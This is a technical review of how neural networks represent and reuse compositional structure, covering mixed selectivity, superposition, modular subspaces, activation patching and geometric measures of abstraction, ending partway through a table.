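# Compositional structure inside neural networks: mixed selectivity, geometry, reuse and stability

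## What counts as compositional structure inside a network?

Compositional generalisation is success on new combinations of parts that a learner has already met separately. For example, a child who has seen a red square and a blue circle can recognise a blue square at first sight. Artificial neural networks often manage something similar, and researchers have looked for what makes it possible in trained networks' single neurons, the arrangement of activity across many neurons, patterns of activity over time, and the larger building blocks of language models. Their interest is partly scientific and partly practical. Knowing a network's internal strategy, the procedure by which it reaches its answers, gives some basis for predicting how it will behave on untested problems.

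### Neurons, layers and transformers

A neural network consists of simple units, called neurons, joined by weighted links. Each neuron's activation depends on the weighted sum of the activations that feed into it, and a learning algorithm adjusts the weights until inputs produce the right outputs (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025, *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*). Neuron *i* has activation aᵢ = f(Σⱼ wᵢⱼaⱼ + bᵢ), where f is a fixed nonlinear function and bᵢ is a learned offset. Most networks arrange their neurons in layers, and each layer takes its input from the one before.

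At any moment, the activations of *n* neurons form a vector of *n* numbers, or a point in an *n*-dimensional activation space with one axis per neuron. Training does not have to give a meaningful variable its own axis. Colour, for example, might lie along a direction to which hundreds of neurons each contribute a little. Several such directions together span a subspace. Because many neurons respond to several variables at once (mixed selectivity), researchers often study subspaces rather than individual neurons.

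A recurrent network feeds its activations from one time step back in at the next, so it can retain information after the input has gone. Its activity traces a path through activation space.

Large language models use a different design, the transformer, which reads text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words). Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a running sum. Each token position carries a vector called the residual stream, and every layer reads from that vector and adds its result back:

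final vector = token embedding + Σ (attention output + MLP output), summed over layers.

Attention heads move information from one token's position to another's. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) blocks are layers of neurons that work on each position separately. From here on, a component means one attention head or one whole MLP block. A head often works in only 64 or 128 dimensions, while the residual stream has anything from hundreds to tens of thousands, so different heads can write into separate subspaces without interfering with each other. Elhage and colleagues also point out that rotating the whole stream, together with all the weights that read from it and write to it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged, so the stream's individual coordinates have no special meaning.

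Developers first pretrain such a model, typically to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of text. Fine-tuning trains the same weights further on a smaller, more specific dataset.

### Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge

The modern argument about networks and composition goes back to 1988, when Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn observed that human abilities come in related groups. For example, anyone who understands "John loves Mary" also understands "Mary loves John". They called this systematicity and explained it by proposing that the two thoughts consist of the same parts, arranged differently. Someone memorising a phrase book, by contrast, can learn one sentence without learning the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn objected that nothing in the design of a neural network prevents it from learning sentences separately in this way, so even if a network has both abilities, its design doesn't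 explain why.

Even the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky, an opponent of this view, accepted that systematicity takes work to obtain in a network. He proposed building it in by multiplying a vector for each role with a vector for whatever fills it. If a network simply adds up vectors for "John", "loves" and "Mary", it gets the same total for "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John". Smolensky's method gives different totals, lover⊗John + beloved⊗Mary for the first sentence and lover⊗Mary + beloved⊗John for the second. Keeping track of which item has which role or attribute is called binding.

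Testing a network on sentences cannot establish that it has compositional structure, even if the test covers every sentence in the language. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, show this with a language of exactly four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A lookup table with four entries handles all of them correctly, and so does a procedure that breaks each sentence into two terms and a relation. The two agree on every possible input, but only the procedure gives a reason why a speaker who understands three of the sentences should also understand the fourth.

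Withholding bRa during training would expose a network that relies on the bare table, which would have no entry for it. This is why so much of this research depends on held-out combinations, but success on them rules out only one of many alternative explanations. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) cites a small transformer that learned modular addition (addition that wraps round, as on a clock face). People would add and carry, but the network used a method based on Fourier transforms. Researchers could not tell this from its correct sums and understood the method only after examining the network's internals.

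Researchers disagree about current networks. Griffiths and colleagues argue that networks and people now have comparable compositional abilities when judged by the same behavioural standards, and that the remaining gap is smaller than ever. Goodale and Mascarenhas think the 1988 challenge is still unmet. They re-examined a network that Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni had trained in 2023 on a long series of miniature artificial languages. They found that it struggled with rules only slightly different from those in its training and made unsystematic errors even on familiar kinds of problem. The two sides disagree more about the conclusion than the method, since Griffiths and colleagues also call for work on how networks represent symbolic computations internally.

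### Represented, reused, combined by a rule

The claim that a network is "compositional inside" can mean at least three things, and papers often shift between them. Suppose a network is shown a dot at some angle, keeps the angle in memory after the dot disappears, and then points either to where the dot was or to the opposite side.

The weakest claim is that the network represents the parts separately, so that the angle can be distinguished in its activity from the instruction to reverse. A stronger claim is that the network reuses the parts, so that the same memory mechanism serves every task with a delay. The strongest claim is that it combines them by a rule. Reversal would then act on whatever angle the memory holds, however the angle got there. A network that had learned delayed pointing and immediate reversed pointing could then do delayed reversed pointing without practice.

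None of these claims implies the next. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (Vegner, de Souza and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by Kobayashi and colleagues in which a transformer learned a task with recombinable hidden variables. A decoder could read those variables from the transformer's activations, but the transformer failed on new combinations because it did not use them. It succeeded only after the experimenters added a second network that took the decoded variables as explicit input. Similarly, a network can reuse a mechanism without learning a general rule for applying it. For example, a memory mechanism might serve twenty tasks through twenty separately learned connections, in which case a twenty-first task would need its own connection learned from scratch.

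Momennejad and Raileanu (2026), in *A Compositional Framework for Open-ended Intelligence*, similarly make a formal distinction between a set P of primitives (minimal reusable operations such as comparison or retrieval) and a set C of operators for combining them. One of their proposed measures counts how often a primitive appears across different task families, which bears on reuse. Another keeps the primitives fixed and changes what the task requires of them, which comes closer to testing the rule for combining primitives.

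A task can also be compositional when the network that performs it is not. Ito, Campbell and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying artificial intelligence through algorithmic generalization*, define a task T as compositional when T(u₁ ∘ u₂) = T(u₁) ∗ T(u₂), so one can work out the answer to the whole from the answers to the parts. This equation describes the task rather than the network, so a lookup table can also satisfy it.

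### Decoding, ablation and activation patching

Researchers check such claims with three kinds of test. One is decoding, in which they record activations for many inputs, label each input with the variable of interest, and train a simple classifier, or probe, to predict the label from the activation vector. If a linear probe succeeds on inputs it has not seen, the activations contain the information in an easily readable form. This does not show that the network uses the information. Sharkey and colleagues recommend treating a successful probe as a source of hypotheses about which parts of a network matter, and using other methods to confirm them.

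*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied vision transformers that count objects and found mismatches in both directions between what probes could decode and what affected the answer. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the image tokens containing the objects, although changing those tokens no longer affected the answer. In middle layers, changing the object tokens flipped the answer even though probes recovered little about the count, so a failed probe does not show that a part of the network is irrelevant to the answer.

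Ablation tests whether a network relies on a component by replacing the component's output with a fixed value, either zero or its average over a dataset. The average is a little more defensible, since zero has no special status among activations. A drop in performance is evidence that the network was relying on the component, but it may only mean that the ablation pushed later layers into states that never occur in normal operation. If performance drops on task 1 but not on task 2, task 1 may just be harder. A double dissociation, in which damage to one part impairs only task 1 and damage to another part impairs only task 2, rules out that explanation.

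An ablation can have no effect even when the network normally uses the ablated component, because other components can compensate. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes backup heads, which do little until an experimenter disables another head and then take over its function. In one study, the backup made up about 70% of the lost contribution, so the ablation showed only the remaining 30%.

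Activation patching is more selective, because it replaces an activation with the value it takes on another input. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, a model completes "The Colosseum is in". The experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt with one activation replaced by its value from the Louvre run, and checks whether the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris". Both prompts are English sentences about a landmark's location, so a shift suggests that the replaced activation carries information about which landmark is named. Patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt would instead identify activations that carry information about the language.

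Copying a clean activation into a corrupted run tests whether that activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying a corrupted activation into a clean run tests whether the clean one is necessary. Suppose component C needs correct signals from both A and B. Restoring A alone then achieves nothing, because B is still wrong, but corrupting A alone breaks the answer. If C needs only one of the two signals, restoring A alone brings the answer back, and corrupting A alone does no harm because B is still correct. Patching in only one direction can therefore miss part of a mechanism.

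Activation patching has a further limitation for studying composition, because experimenters usually patch parts one at a time and composition concerns how they act together. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, analyze the case where site A feeds site B. Let a and b be their outputs, a₀ the normal value of a, and ma + c the value B settles on when it recomputes from A. Suppose the model's output includes a term proportional to (a − a₀)(b − ma − c). Patching A alone lets B recompute, so the second factor is zero. Patching B alone leaves A at its normal value, so the first factor is zero. Single-site patching therefore misses the interaction. If we allow effects up to cubic order, single-site patching of two sites connected in this linear way leaves 3 of the 10 dimensions of possible mechanisms undetermined. With five sites, it leaves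 40 of 56 undetermined.

The remedy is to change both sites together. Kadu and colleagues did this in GPT-2 small, an early language model, on the attention heads that help it complete "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to" with "Mary". In the median run, changing an upstream head altered the effect of a downstream one by 2.62% of its typical size. They call the result exploratory, but in this case measuring the heads one at a time would have been reasonably accurate.

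A circuit is a small set of components or neurons that causes a behaviour, and no single test is enough to support a claim about one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls for evidence that patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement circuit preserves it, and the effect carries over to held-out examples.

### Four degrees of novelty

Held-out examples can be new in very different ways. In the mildest case, only the inputs are new. For example, the pointing network gets an angle between its training angles, which it can handle by interpolation.

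The next case is a new surface format, where the same problem is written differently, as when "3 + 5" becomes "three plus five". Format can affect scores a great deal. Vegner and colleagues discuss a benchmark called COGS, in which models translate sentences into logical formulas. A revised version changed details of how the formulas are written but not their meaning. The same models then did much better on new sentence structures, so some of their apparent failure to compose was trouble with notation.

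Compositional generalisation means handling new combinations of known parts. According to Ito and colleagues, a fair test must use only basic elements and operations that appeared in training. They also distinguish recombination at a familiar length from longer or deeper problems, which require more than recombination. In the linguistic literature, Robert Hadley offers a finer scale, which runs from familiar words in positions they have already occupied, the weakest grade, to words in positions entirely new to them, the strongest.

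Many tests of compositionality are easier than they appear. The SCAN benchmark has 20,910 commands, such as "jump opposite left and walk thrice", built from 13 words. Even with 98% of the training data withheld, every test command without a conjunction (a word such as "and") still occurred in training, eight times on average. The problem is worse with large pretrained models, because outsiders rarely know what was in the training text and so cannot confirm that a combination is new.

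The furthest step is a new task family, where a family is a set of tasks built from a shared stock of steps or variables. The pointing tasks form one family. Judging which of two tones lasted longer belongs to another, though it also requires holding a quantity in memory. If the network uses its old memory mechanism for the tone task, that is much stronger evidence that the mechanism is reusable than success on any number of new angles.

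### Stable in what respect?

A structure found once, in one network, may be an accident of that network. A structure can be stable across inputs, training runs, training time, model size or fine-tuning, and evidence for one kind of stability is not evidence for the others. Momennejad and Raileanu list stability across model size and fine-tuning among the questions that still need comparative study.

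Stability across inputs is the easiest property to take for granted. Sharkey and colleagues report work by Miller and colleagues in which circuits matched the full model well on average over a task but poorly on individual examples. An average may not reveal that a model uses different procedures for different cases.

Components are hard to match across training runs that start from different random weights. Neuron 12 in one run doesn't correspond to neuron 12 in the next, and the residual stream can be rotated arbitrarily, so researchers have to compare arrangements and functions instead of coordinates. To study changes during training, they need copies of the network saved at intervals, because a structure may form well before the behaviour it supports, or disappear later while the answers stay correct. Models of different sizes have different numbers of layers and heads, so a component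 in one has no obvious counterpart in another.

Fine-tuning makes direct comparison easier because every head and neuron keeps its position. However, a head may have a different function after fine-tuning, and a function may move to another head even if the model's answers stay the same.

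## What do neurons that respond to several things at once tell us?

A neuron that responds to only one variable has pure selectivity. The clearest sign of separate parts would be separate groups of these neurons, some for colour and others for shape, but recordings from animals rarely show this. *The computational role of structure in neural activity and connectivity* (Ostojic and Fusi, 2023) reviews work from across the brain in which neurons typically respond to random-looking mixtures of variables. Neurons in many trained networks respond in the same way.

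There are two kinds of mixing. Take a colour *a* and a shape *b*, each coded as 0 or 1. One can write any neuron's response to the four combinations as

r = w₀ + w₁a + w₂b + w₃ab.

In a purely selective neuron, only w₁ or only w₂ is nonzero. In a neuron with linear mixed selectivity, w₁ and w₂ are both nonzero but w₃ is zero, so the effects of colour and shape add. If w₃ is nonzero, the effect of colour depends on the shape, and the neuron has nonlinear mixed selectivity. *Using fMRI to examine nonlinear mixed selectivity tuning to task and category* describes this dependence as a statistical interaction effect. *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks* (Rigotti, Barak and colleagues, 2013) argues that nonlinear mixed selectivity gives a population of neurons abilities that specialised neurons lack.

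### A grid of colours and shapes

Suppose objects are blue (a = 0) or red (a = 1), and circles (b = 0) or squares (b = 1). A downstream neuron has to respond when exactly one of a and b is 1.

| Object | a | b | ab | a + b − 2ab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue circle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Red circle | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Blue square | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Red square | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If the downstream neuron receives input only from a neuron for *a* and a neuron for *b*, it computes w₁a + w₂b + c and responds when the total is positive. It responds to the red circle and the blue square only if w₁ + c > 0 and w₂ + c > 0, so w₁ + w₂ + 2c > 0. It also has to stay silent for the blue circle and the red square, which requires c ≤ 0 and w₁ + w₂ + c ≤ 0, so w₁ + w₂ + 2c ≤ 0. No weights satisfy both. Adding neurons with linear mixed selectivity doesn't help, because the total still has the form w₁a + w₂b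 + c. Adding one neuron that codes the product *ab* solves the problem, since a + b − 2ab gives the right answer in every row.

Geometrically, the neurons for *a* and *b* place the four objects at the corners of a flat square. The product neuron lifts one of them, the red square, out of that plane, so the four points form a tetrahedron. There are 16 ways to sort four objects into "respond" and "don't respond". A linear readout can produce 14 of them from the flat square and all 16 from the tetrahedron. The advantage Rigotti and colleagues had in mind is that downstream neurons can compute more functions.

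The extra dimension makes compositional generalisation harder. Suppose the readout trains on every object except the red square. With only the neurons for *a* and *b*, its total for the red square must equal the total for the red circle plus the total for the blue square minus the total for the blue circle. The product neuron was inactive for all three training objects, so training never adjusted its weight. When the red square appears, that arbitrary weight enters the total. Ostojic and Fusi describe the same trade-off for whole populations, where random high-dimensional activity supports many readouts but generalises poorly. Measures such as parallelism and cross-condition generalisation therefore assess how the population's activity is arranged instead of counting mixed neurons.

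Rigotti and colleagues analysed recordings from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys remembering sequences of objects. They could decode every relevant aspect of the task from the population's activity, even after removing individual neurons' selectivity to that aspect. The activity also had fewer dimensions on trials where the monkeys made mistakes. This links dimensionality to performance, though a lapse of attention could have caused both the mistakes and the lower dimensionality.

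It is less clear how much nonlinear mixing brains contain. *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal* reports only limited amounts in both areas. Johnston, Palmer and Freedman (2020), in *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation*, say that neurons almost always mix features nonlinearly to some degree. Both can be true if the mixing is common but weak. Johnston and colleagues also propose a different benefit: coding features jointly lets unreliable neurons transmit information reliably. So finding many neurons that mix features nonlinearly doesn't show that the mixing is there for flexible readout.

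### Why training produces mixed neurons

In artificial networks, mixed selectivity can arise simply because it is quicker to learn. *Make Haste Slowly* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2025) derives this for networks of ReLU neurons, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. For any given input, a ReLU neuron is therefore either off or linear. Grouping the neurons that switch on for the same inputs turns the network into a set of linear pathways with on/off switches. This helps because the mathematics of learning in linear networks is well understood. Jarvis and colleagues looked for the smallest set of pathways that would reproduce a ReLU network's progress throughout training.

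The main task was to list an object's properties in one of three contexts. Some properties applied in every context and others in only one. The trained network had one pathway that was always on and three more that were each on in two of the three contexts. No neuron was specific to a single context, whereas an engineer might have built a separate pathway for each.

A simplified calculation shows how this can work. Let R₁, R₂ and R₃ be the outputs that an object needs in the three contexts, beyond what the common pathway supplies, and let P₁₂ be the output of the pathway that is on in contexts 1 and 2. Suppose

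P₁₂ = (R₁ + R₂ − R₃)/2, P₁₃ = (R₁ + R₃ − R₂)/2, P₂₃ = (R₂ + R₃ − R₁)/2.

In context 1, the first two pathways are on, and P₁₂ + P₁₃ = R₁. The other contexts work the same way. Each pathway's output is wrong by itself, but the errors cancel in the sum.

This arrangement emerges because it learns fastest. How fast a linear pathway learns depends on how strongly its inputs and target outputs correlate across the examples it trains on, and a pathway that is on in two contexts trains on more examples than one that is on in a single context. Jarvis and colleagues simulated a version with one pathway per context, and it learned more slowly than the ReLU network. Sharing also increased with the number of contexts. With five contexts, each context pathway was on in four. Adding a second hidden layer did not change the two-out-of-three pattern.

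Jarvis and colleagues trained a network on the "exactly one is 1" problem with a third input that separated the two answers by a margin of 2Δ. Any positive margin makes a linear solution possible, but the network learned a nonlinear one when Δ was below about √(2/3), or 0.82, because the nonlinear solution was then faster to learn. Nonlinear mixed selectivity in a trained network therefore doesn't prove that the task required it.

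The theory assumes that the network's weights line up early in training with the main directions of variation in the data, and it is useful only when a few pathways are enough. Every object appeared in every context during training, so the experiments show sharing among familiar combinations but do not test new ones.

### Superposition and polysemanticity

In research on artificial networks, a polysemantic neuron is one that several different features activate. A related term, superposition, applies to a population of neurons. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, describe it as several features sharing a limited set of dimensions.

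Neurons can be mixed without superposition. Suppose one neuron's activity is *a* + *b* and another's is *a* − *b*. Both respond to both variables, but half the sum of their activities gives *a* exactly and half the difference gives *b*. The two variables have perpendicular directions that don't line up with the neurons. Superposition occurs if the same two neurons represent three features, for example with directions 120 degrees apart. A readout along any one direction then also picks up −½ of each of the other two features. No rotation can remove this interference, because a plane can't contain three mutually perpendicular directions. Neither example contains a product term, so superposition is also distinct from nonlinear mixed selectivity.

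The first example matters more for the question of modules. Saha and colleagues point out that one could rotate two entirely independent computations until every neuron took part in both. The computations would still be independent, but examining the neurons one at a time would show only mixing.

### Clusters of specialised neurons

Some networks do divide their work between neurons. In 2019 Guangyu Robert Yang and colleagues trained recurrent networks of 256 neurons on 20 short tasks at once. Some tasks asked the network to point towards a stimulus or away from it, others to choose the stronger of two stimuli, and others to do something similar after a delay. To find out which neurons took part in which tasks, they used task variance. TVᵢ(A) is the variance of neuron *i*'s activity across the different stimuli of task A. The measure ignores which stimuli the neuron prefers and records only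 how much its activity depends on them. For two tasks they computed the fractional task variance,

FTVᵢ(A, B) = (TVᵢ(A) − TVᵢ(B)) / (TVᵢ(A) + TVᵢ(B)),

which is +1 for a neuron that varies only in task A, −1 for one that varies only in task B, and 0 for one that varies equally in both.

The neurons of one typical network fell into about 15 clusters, and silencing a cluster impaired the tasks in which its neurons' activity varied. The clearest case involved two tasks in which the network received stimuli on two channels and had to ignore one of them. Each task had its own group of neurons, and both tasks also used a third group. Silencing either task's own group disabled only that task (a double dissociation), while silencing the shared group impaired all the decision tasks that Yang's team tested.

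Whether clusters appeared depended most on the activation function, the rule that turns a neuron's input into its output. Yang and colleagues varied the function and several other design choices across 256 networks. More than 80% of the networks with softplus or ReLU neurons, whose output has no upper limit, had more than five clusters. With tanh neurons, whose output levels off at −1 and +1, or with a version of tanh that outputs zero for negative inputs, about 80% had only two clusters, the minimum the clustering method could return.

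Nobody has fully explained the difference. Ostojic and Fusi cite work in which non-negative activity, combined with pressure to save energy, pushes separate variables onto separate neurons. But non-negativity alone cannot be enough, because networks using the cut-off version of tanh, which is also non-negative, usually lacked clusters. It may also matter that tanh is almost linear for small inputs. In a linear network, as in the residual stream, no axis is special, so nothing favours placing a function on particular neurons.

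Whether clusters form also depends on the order of training, not just on the tasks. When Yang and colleagues trained networks on the tasks one after another, using a method that protected earlier learning, more neurons served both of the channel-ignoring tasks. Recordings from monkeys doing similar tasks resembled these networks more than the clustered ones.

### Modules that cut across neurons

Saha and colleagues asked whether tanh networks have modules after all, in subspaces that do not line up with neurons. They multiply the activity vector *h* by a matrix Q and divide the result into three blocks,

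Qh = [z_A, z_B, z_res],

where z_A is for one task, z_B is for the other, and z_res holds whatever is left over. They allow Q three degrees of freedom:

- **Permutation.** Q only reorders the neurons, so each block is a set of whole neurons.
- **Orthogonal.** Q may rotate the activity space, which preserves all lengths and angles. Each block can then draw on every neuron, but the blocks must be perpendicular.
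- **Linear.** Q may also stretch and skew the space, within a limit on how unevenly it stretches different directions. This can separate two subspaces that meet at a slant.

For recurrent networks, Saha and colleagues train Q together with two linear readouts. One must produce the answers to task A from z_A alone, and the other must produce the answers to task B from z_B alone. The training loss is the sum of the two readouts' errors, plus a term that keeps Q within its family. Gradient descent can't search over permutations directly, so they train a matrix of soft assignments, whose rows and columns each sum to 1, and round it to the nearest permutation. The searches start from a ranking of neurons by fractional task variance, except the search for a linear map, which starts from the trained rotation.

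The loss rewards each block only for containing enough information for its own task, so the researchers use ablation to check whether the network depends on it. At every time step they set z_A to zero, convert back to ordinary neural activity with Q⁻¹, and let the network continue. They then do the same with z_B. Their double-dissociation index (DDI) is

DDI = max(0, smaller intended drop − larger unintended drop),

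where the intended drop is the loss of accuracy on the task that the ablation targets, and the unintended drop is the loss on the other.

One of their experiments shows how the index works. Networks received a stimulus with noisy motion and colour, and a cue specified which of the two to judge. Their normal accuracy was 87.2% on both. Removing the motion subspace cut accuracy to 50.8% on motion and 83.6% on colour. Removing the colour subspace cut it to 55.8% on colour and 84.6% on motion. Subtracting the larger unintended drop (3.6 points) from the smaller intended drop (31.4 points) gives an index of about 0.28. Guessing is 50% accurate on a two-way choice, so even a perfect dissociation could not have scored much above 0.37.

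For their main comparison, Saha and colleagues used networks trained on 11 tasks from Yang's family and chose two tasks with no steps in common. One task was to respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and the other was to report the stronger of two stimuli. In softplus networks, 74% of neurons specialised in one of the two tasks, compared with 30% in tanh networks.

| How the activity is divided | DDI, softplus | DDI, tanh |
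|---|---|---|
| By neuron, using task variance | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Orthogonal map | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

The softplus networks had modules at every level. In the tanh networks, silencing the most specialised neurons damaged the wrong task so much that the index was zero, and searching for a better set of neurons raised it only to 0.08. A rotation revealed a clear double dissociation, so mixed neurons do not rule out modules.

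Two modules can show a double dissociation even when each serves more than one task. In the three-context network of Jarvis and colleagues, pathway P₁₂ serves contexts 1 and 2, and pathway P₁₃ serves contexts 1 and 3. Removing P₁₂ would disrupt context 2 and spare context 3, and removing P₁₃ would do the reverse.

### Can a flexible map create the modules it finds?

The more freedom Q has, the more easily it will find a separation. Every permutation is an orthogonal map and every orthogonal map is linear, so a perfect search could never do worse at a more flexible level. Some of the rise from 0.00 to 0.47 therefore comes from the added flexibility itself. The 0.47 also matches the best result across all the subspace sizes and stretching limits that Saha and colleagues tried.

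The most convincing of several answers to this objection comes from other pairs of tasks in the same networks. One pair was choosing the stronger stimulus with and without a delay, and another was making that choice with and without a distracting second channel. Even with the most favourable settings, the linear map's index for these pairs never exceeded 0.052 in softplus networks or 0.002 in tanh networks. Each task had its own instruction signal, as in the successful pair, so different instructions alone are not enough for the method to produce a dissociation.

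In the motion and colour networks, neither sets of neurons nor rotations gave an index much above zero at any subspace size, so the result there depends entirely on the linear map. The learned maps had an average index of 0.261. Random maps that stretched the space by the same amounts, but in random directions, averaged 0.0009. This is a weak control, because a random direction in a 256-dimensional space is unlikely to affect anything important. Saha and colleagues also retrained the maps after shuffling the correct answers, and these averaged 0.010. This control is fairer because it repeats the whole search, although shuffled answers leave the search with no real signal to find. Together with the failed task pairs, the controls make it unlikely that the method finds a dissociation where none exists. They are weaker evidence on whether it exaggerates the size of a real one.

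The same networks also contain information that a decoder can read but the network does not need. Saha and colleagues used regression to find the single directions that best predicted motion and colour. Each accounted for about 77% of the variance in its variable, and the two were almost perpendicular. Removing either direction changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. The network depended on a larger subspace of about 15 dimensions.

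The evidence from vision and language models is less direct. Saha and colleagues trained Q on pairs of inputs that shared one property and differed in another, such as the same scene in two painting styles, or two sentences with the same grammar and different words. They then checked whether an input's nearest neighbours in each subspace shared the intended property. In the vision model Swin-Base, an image's neighbours in the style subspace were 16 times as likely to share its style as its neighbours in the content subspace. The ratio was 7 for rotations and 1.1 for permutations. Shuffling the labels removed the effect in Swin-Base. Grammar and meaning separated similarly in three language models, but ResNets, an older family of vision models, showed little separation of content and style at any level. The researchers did not remove the subspaces and measure what the models could no longer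 do, so these results are closer to successful probes than to evidence of modules that the models need.

The index also cannot detect reuse. In an ideally compositional network with one module for comparing stimuli and another for memory, damaging the comparison module would impair the choice task with and without a delay, while damaging the memory module would impair only the delayed version. No damage could impair the immediate version and spare the delayed one, so the index would be zero. The index can detect when two unrelated tasks use separate parts of the network, but when tasks share a step, it cannot distinguish a reused module from a network whose functions are all mixed together.

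### Masks, sparsity and recombination

Other researchers have looked for modules among the weights. In 2021 Róbert Csordás, Sjoerd van Steenkiste and Jürgen Schmidhuber froze the weights of trained networks and learned a mask for each function, which kept the weights needed for that function and switched off the rest. They found that networks often used different weights for the same operation when it occurred in different places, which is specialisation without reuse. In 2023 Michael Lepori, Thomas Serre and Ellie Pavlick applied a similar method to tasks made of two subroutines. They often found a subnetwork for one subroutine that they could remove while the model could still perform the other. The two results are compatible, since a network can use separate weights for different functions and still learn the same function twice.

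In *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks*, Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026) tested whether pressure towards fewer connections produces modules. They trained a network with three hidden layers to compute five functions of two binary numbers: a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b). The training loss included a penalty on the size of the weights. After training, they switched off each weight in turn and measured how much each function's output changed. They defined each function's subnetwork as roughly the quarter of weights in each layer that affected its output most.

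When the penalty was strong enough, these subnetworks were small and performed their own function almost as well as the full network, but did worse on the others. A penalty proportional to the absolute size of each weight, which drives many weights to zero, gave smaller and more accurate subnetworks than one proportional to the square, which mostly shrinks weights without eliminating them. Shi and colleagues also scored how strongly the influence of the selected weights was concentrated on single functions. In the deepest hidden layer, the median score rose from 0.52 to 0.88 between the 1,000th and 5,000th pass through the training data, while the first layer stayed comparatively general. The network's design probably encouraged this pattern, because each function had its own block of outputs and the deepest hidden layer is closest to them. Similar subnetworks appeared with logical rules,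 with images of digits and in a very small transformer.

Shi and colleagues then tried to recombine the subnetworks. They computed *a* + *b* with the addition subnetwork, then passed the result and *a* to the multiplication subnetwork to get *a*(*a* + *b*). In a second version, they computed *a*² and *ab* separately and added the results. Under the two strongest penalties in this test, both versions matched or exceeded the full network's accuracy on *a*(*a* + *b*) without retraining. Recombination also worked in networks trained without a penalty, but it needed much larger subnetworks.

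This goes further than a double dissociation because it shows that the parts still work in a new arrangement. But the experimenters chose the arrangement, rounded each intermediate result to binary digits, and fed that result back through the network's ordinary inputs. The network had also trained on a(a + b) directly, so it never had to find either route by itself.

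## What geometry marks a reusable representation?

When Shi and colleagues recombined subnetworks, they did the routing themselves. For a network to recombine parts by itself, a readout that decodes a variable in one setting must also work in another. For example, a colour readout learned on circles should also work on squares. This depends on how the vectors for the different combinations of colour and shape are arranged in activation space. The standard ways of measuring this arrangement come from *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, a study of monkeys by Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020).

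### Sums of vectors

Let r(a, b) be a network's average activation vector for an object of colour *a* and shape *b*. The representation factorises linearly if

r(a, b) ≈ m + u_a + v_b,

where *m* is a constant vector, u_a depends only on the colour, and v_b depends only on the shape. Three of the four combinations then determine the fourth:

r(red, square) ≈ r(red, circle) + r(blue, square) − r(blue, circle).

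Geometrically, the four points form a parallelogram. They form a rectangle if the colour and shape directions are also orthogonal, meaning that

(u_red − u_blue) · (v_square − v_circle) = 0.

Orthogonality matters because changing the shape then has no effect on a reading taken along the colour direction. Neither property requires specialised neurons.

The vocabulary in this field is inconsistent. Bernardi and colleagues call a variable "abstract" if a linear decoder trained in some conditions can read it in others. Ostojic and Fusi use "disentangled" and "factorised" for variables encoded along orthogonal directions. Other researchers use all three words more or less interchangeably.

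### The parallelism score and cross-condition generalisation

The parallelism score measures whether a variable keeps the same direction when other variables change. To compute it, one splits the conditions of a task into two equal groups, such as red objects and blue objects, and pairs each condition in one group with a condition in the other. Each pair gives a unit vector,

vᵢ = (f(pᵢ) − f(nᵢ)) / |f(pᵢ) − f(nᵢ)|,

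where f(pᵢ) and f(nᵢ) are the mean activation vectors of the two conditions. The score is the average cosine between these vectors, for whichever pairing makes that average largest:

parallelism score = max over pairings of the mean of vᵢ · vⱼ, for i < j.

Eight conditions give four vectors, six angles between them and 24 possible pairings. Bernardi and colleagues try every pairing to avoid assuming in advance which conditions belong together. A score of 1 means all the vectors point the same way, while randomly placed points in a high-dimensional space score close to 0.

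Cross-condition generalisation tests a decoder directly. Ordinary cross-validation holds out some trials from every condition, so the decoder has met all the conditions before. Here the experimenter holds out whole conditions:

cross-condition generalisation = average over choices of S of the accuracy of a linear decoder trained on S and tested on the other conditions.

With eight conditions, Bernardi and colleagues trained on three from each group and tested on the remaining two.

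Evidence of composition is stronger when several variables pass the test in the same population, because a single variable can have a high value without composition. If a network discarded shape altogether, red circles and red squares would map to the same point and a colour decoder would generalise perfectly, but the network would have no shape information to combine with colour.

### Bending the square

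The grid of colours and shapes shows what a representation gives up to score well on these measures. Suppose the product neuron has an adjustable strength *c*, and the three neurons represent each object as (a, b, c·ab), with a = 1 for red and b = 1 for a square. As *c* increases, the red square moves further from the plane through the other three objects.

Going from blue to red moves the activity by (1, 0, 0) for circles and by (1, 0, c) for squares. The cosine between these directions, which is also the parallelism score for colour, is

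1/√(1 + c²).

A maximum-margin decoder places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side. If it is trained on circles, it labels a shape red when the first neuron's activity exceeds ½, and this rule also works on squares for any value of *c*. If it is trained on squares, it adds the first neuron's activity to *c* times the third neuron's activity and labels the shape red when the total exceeds (1 + c²)/2. A red circle gives a total of 1, so the decoder labels it correctly only if *c* is below 1. At *c* = 2 the threshold is 2.5, so the decoder labels every circle blue and gets half of them right.

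| c | Parallelism score | Trained on circles, tested on squares | Trained on squares, tested on circles | Gap for "exactly one is 1" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
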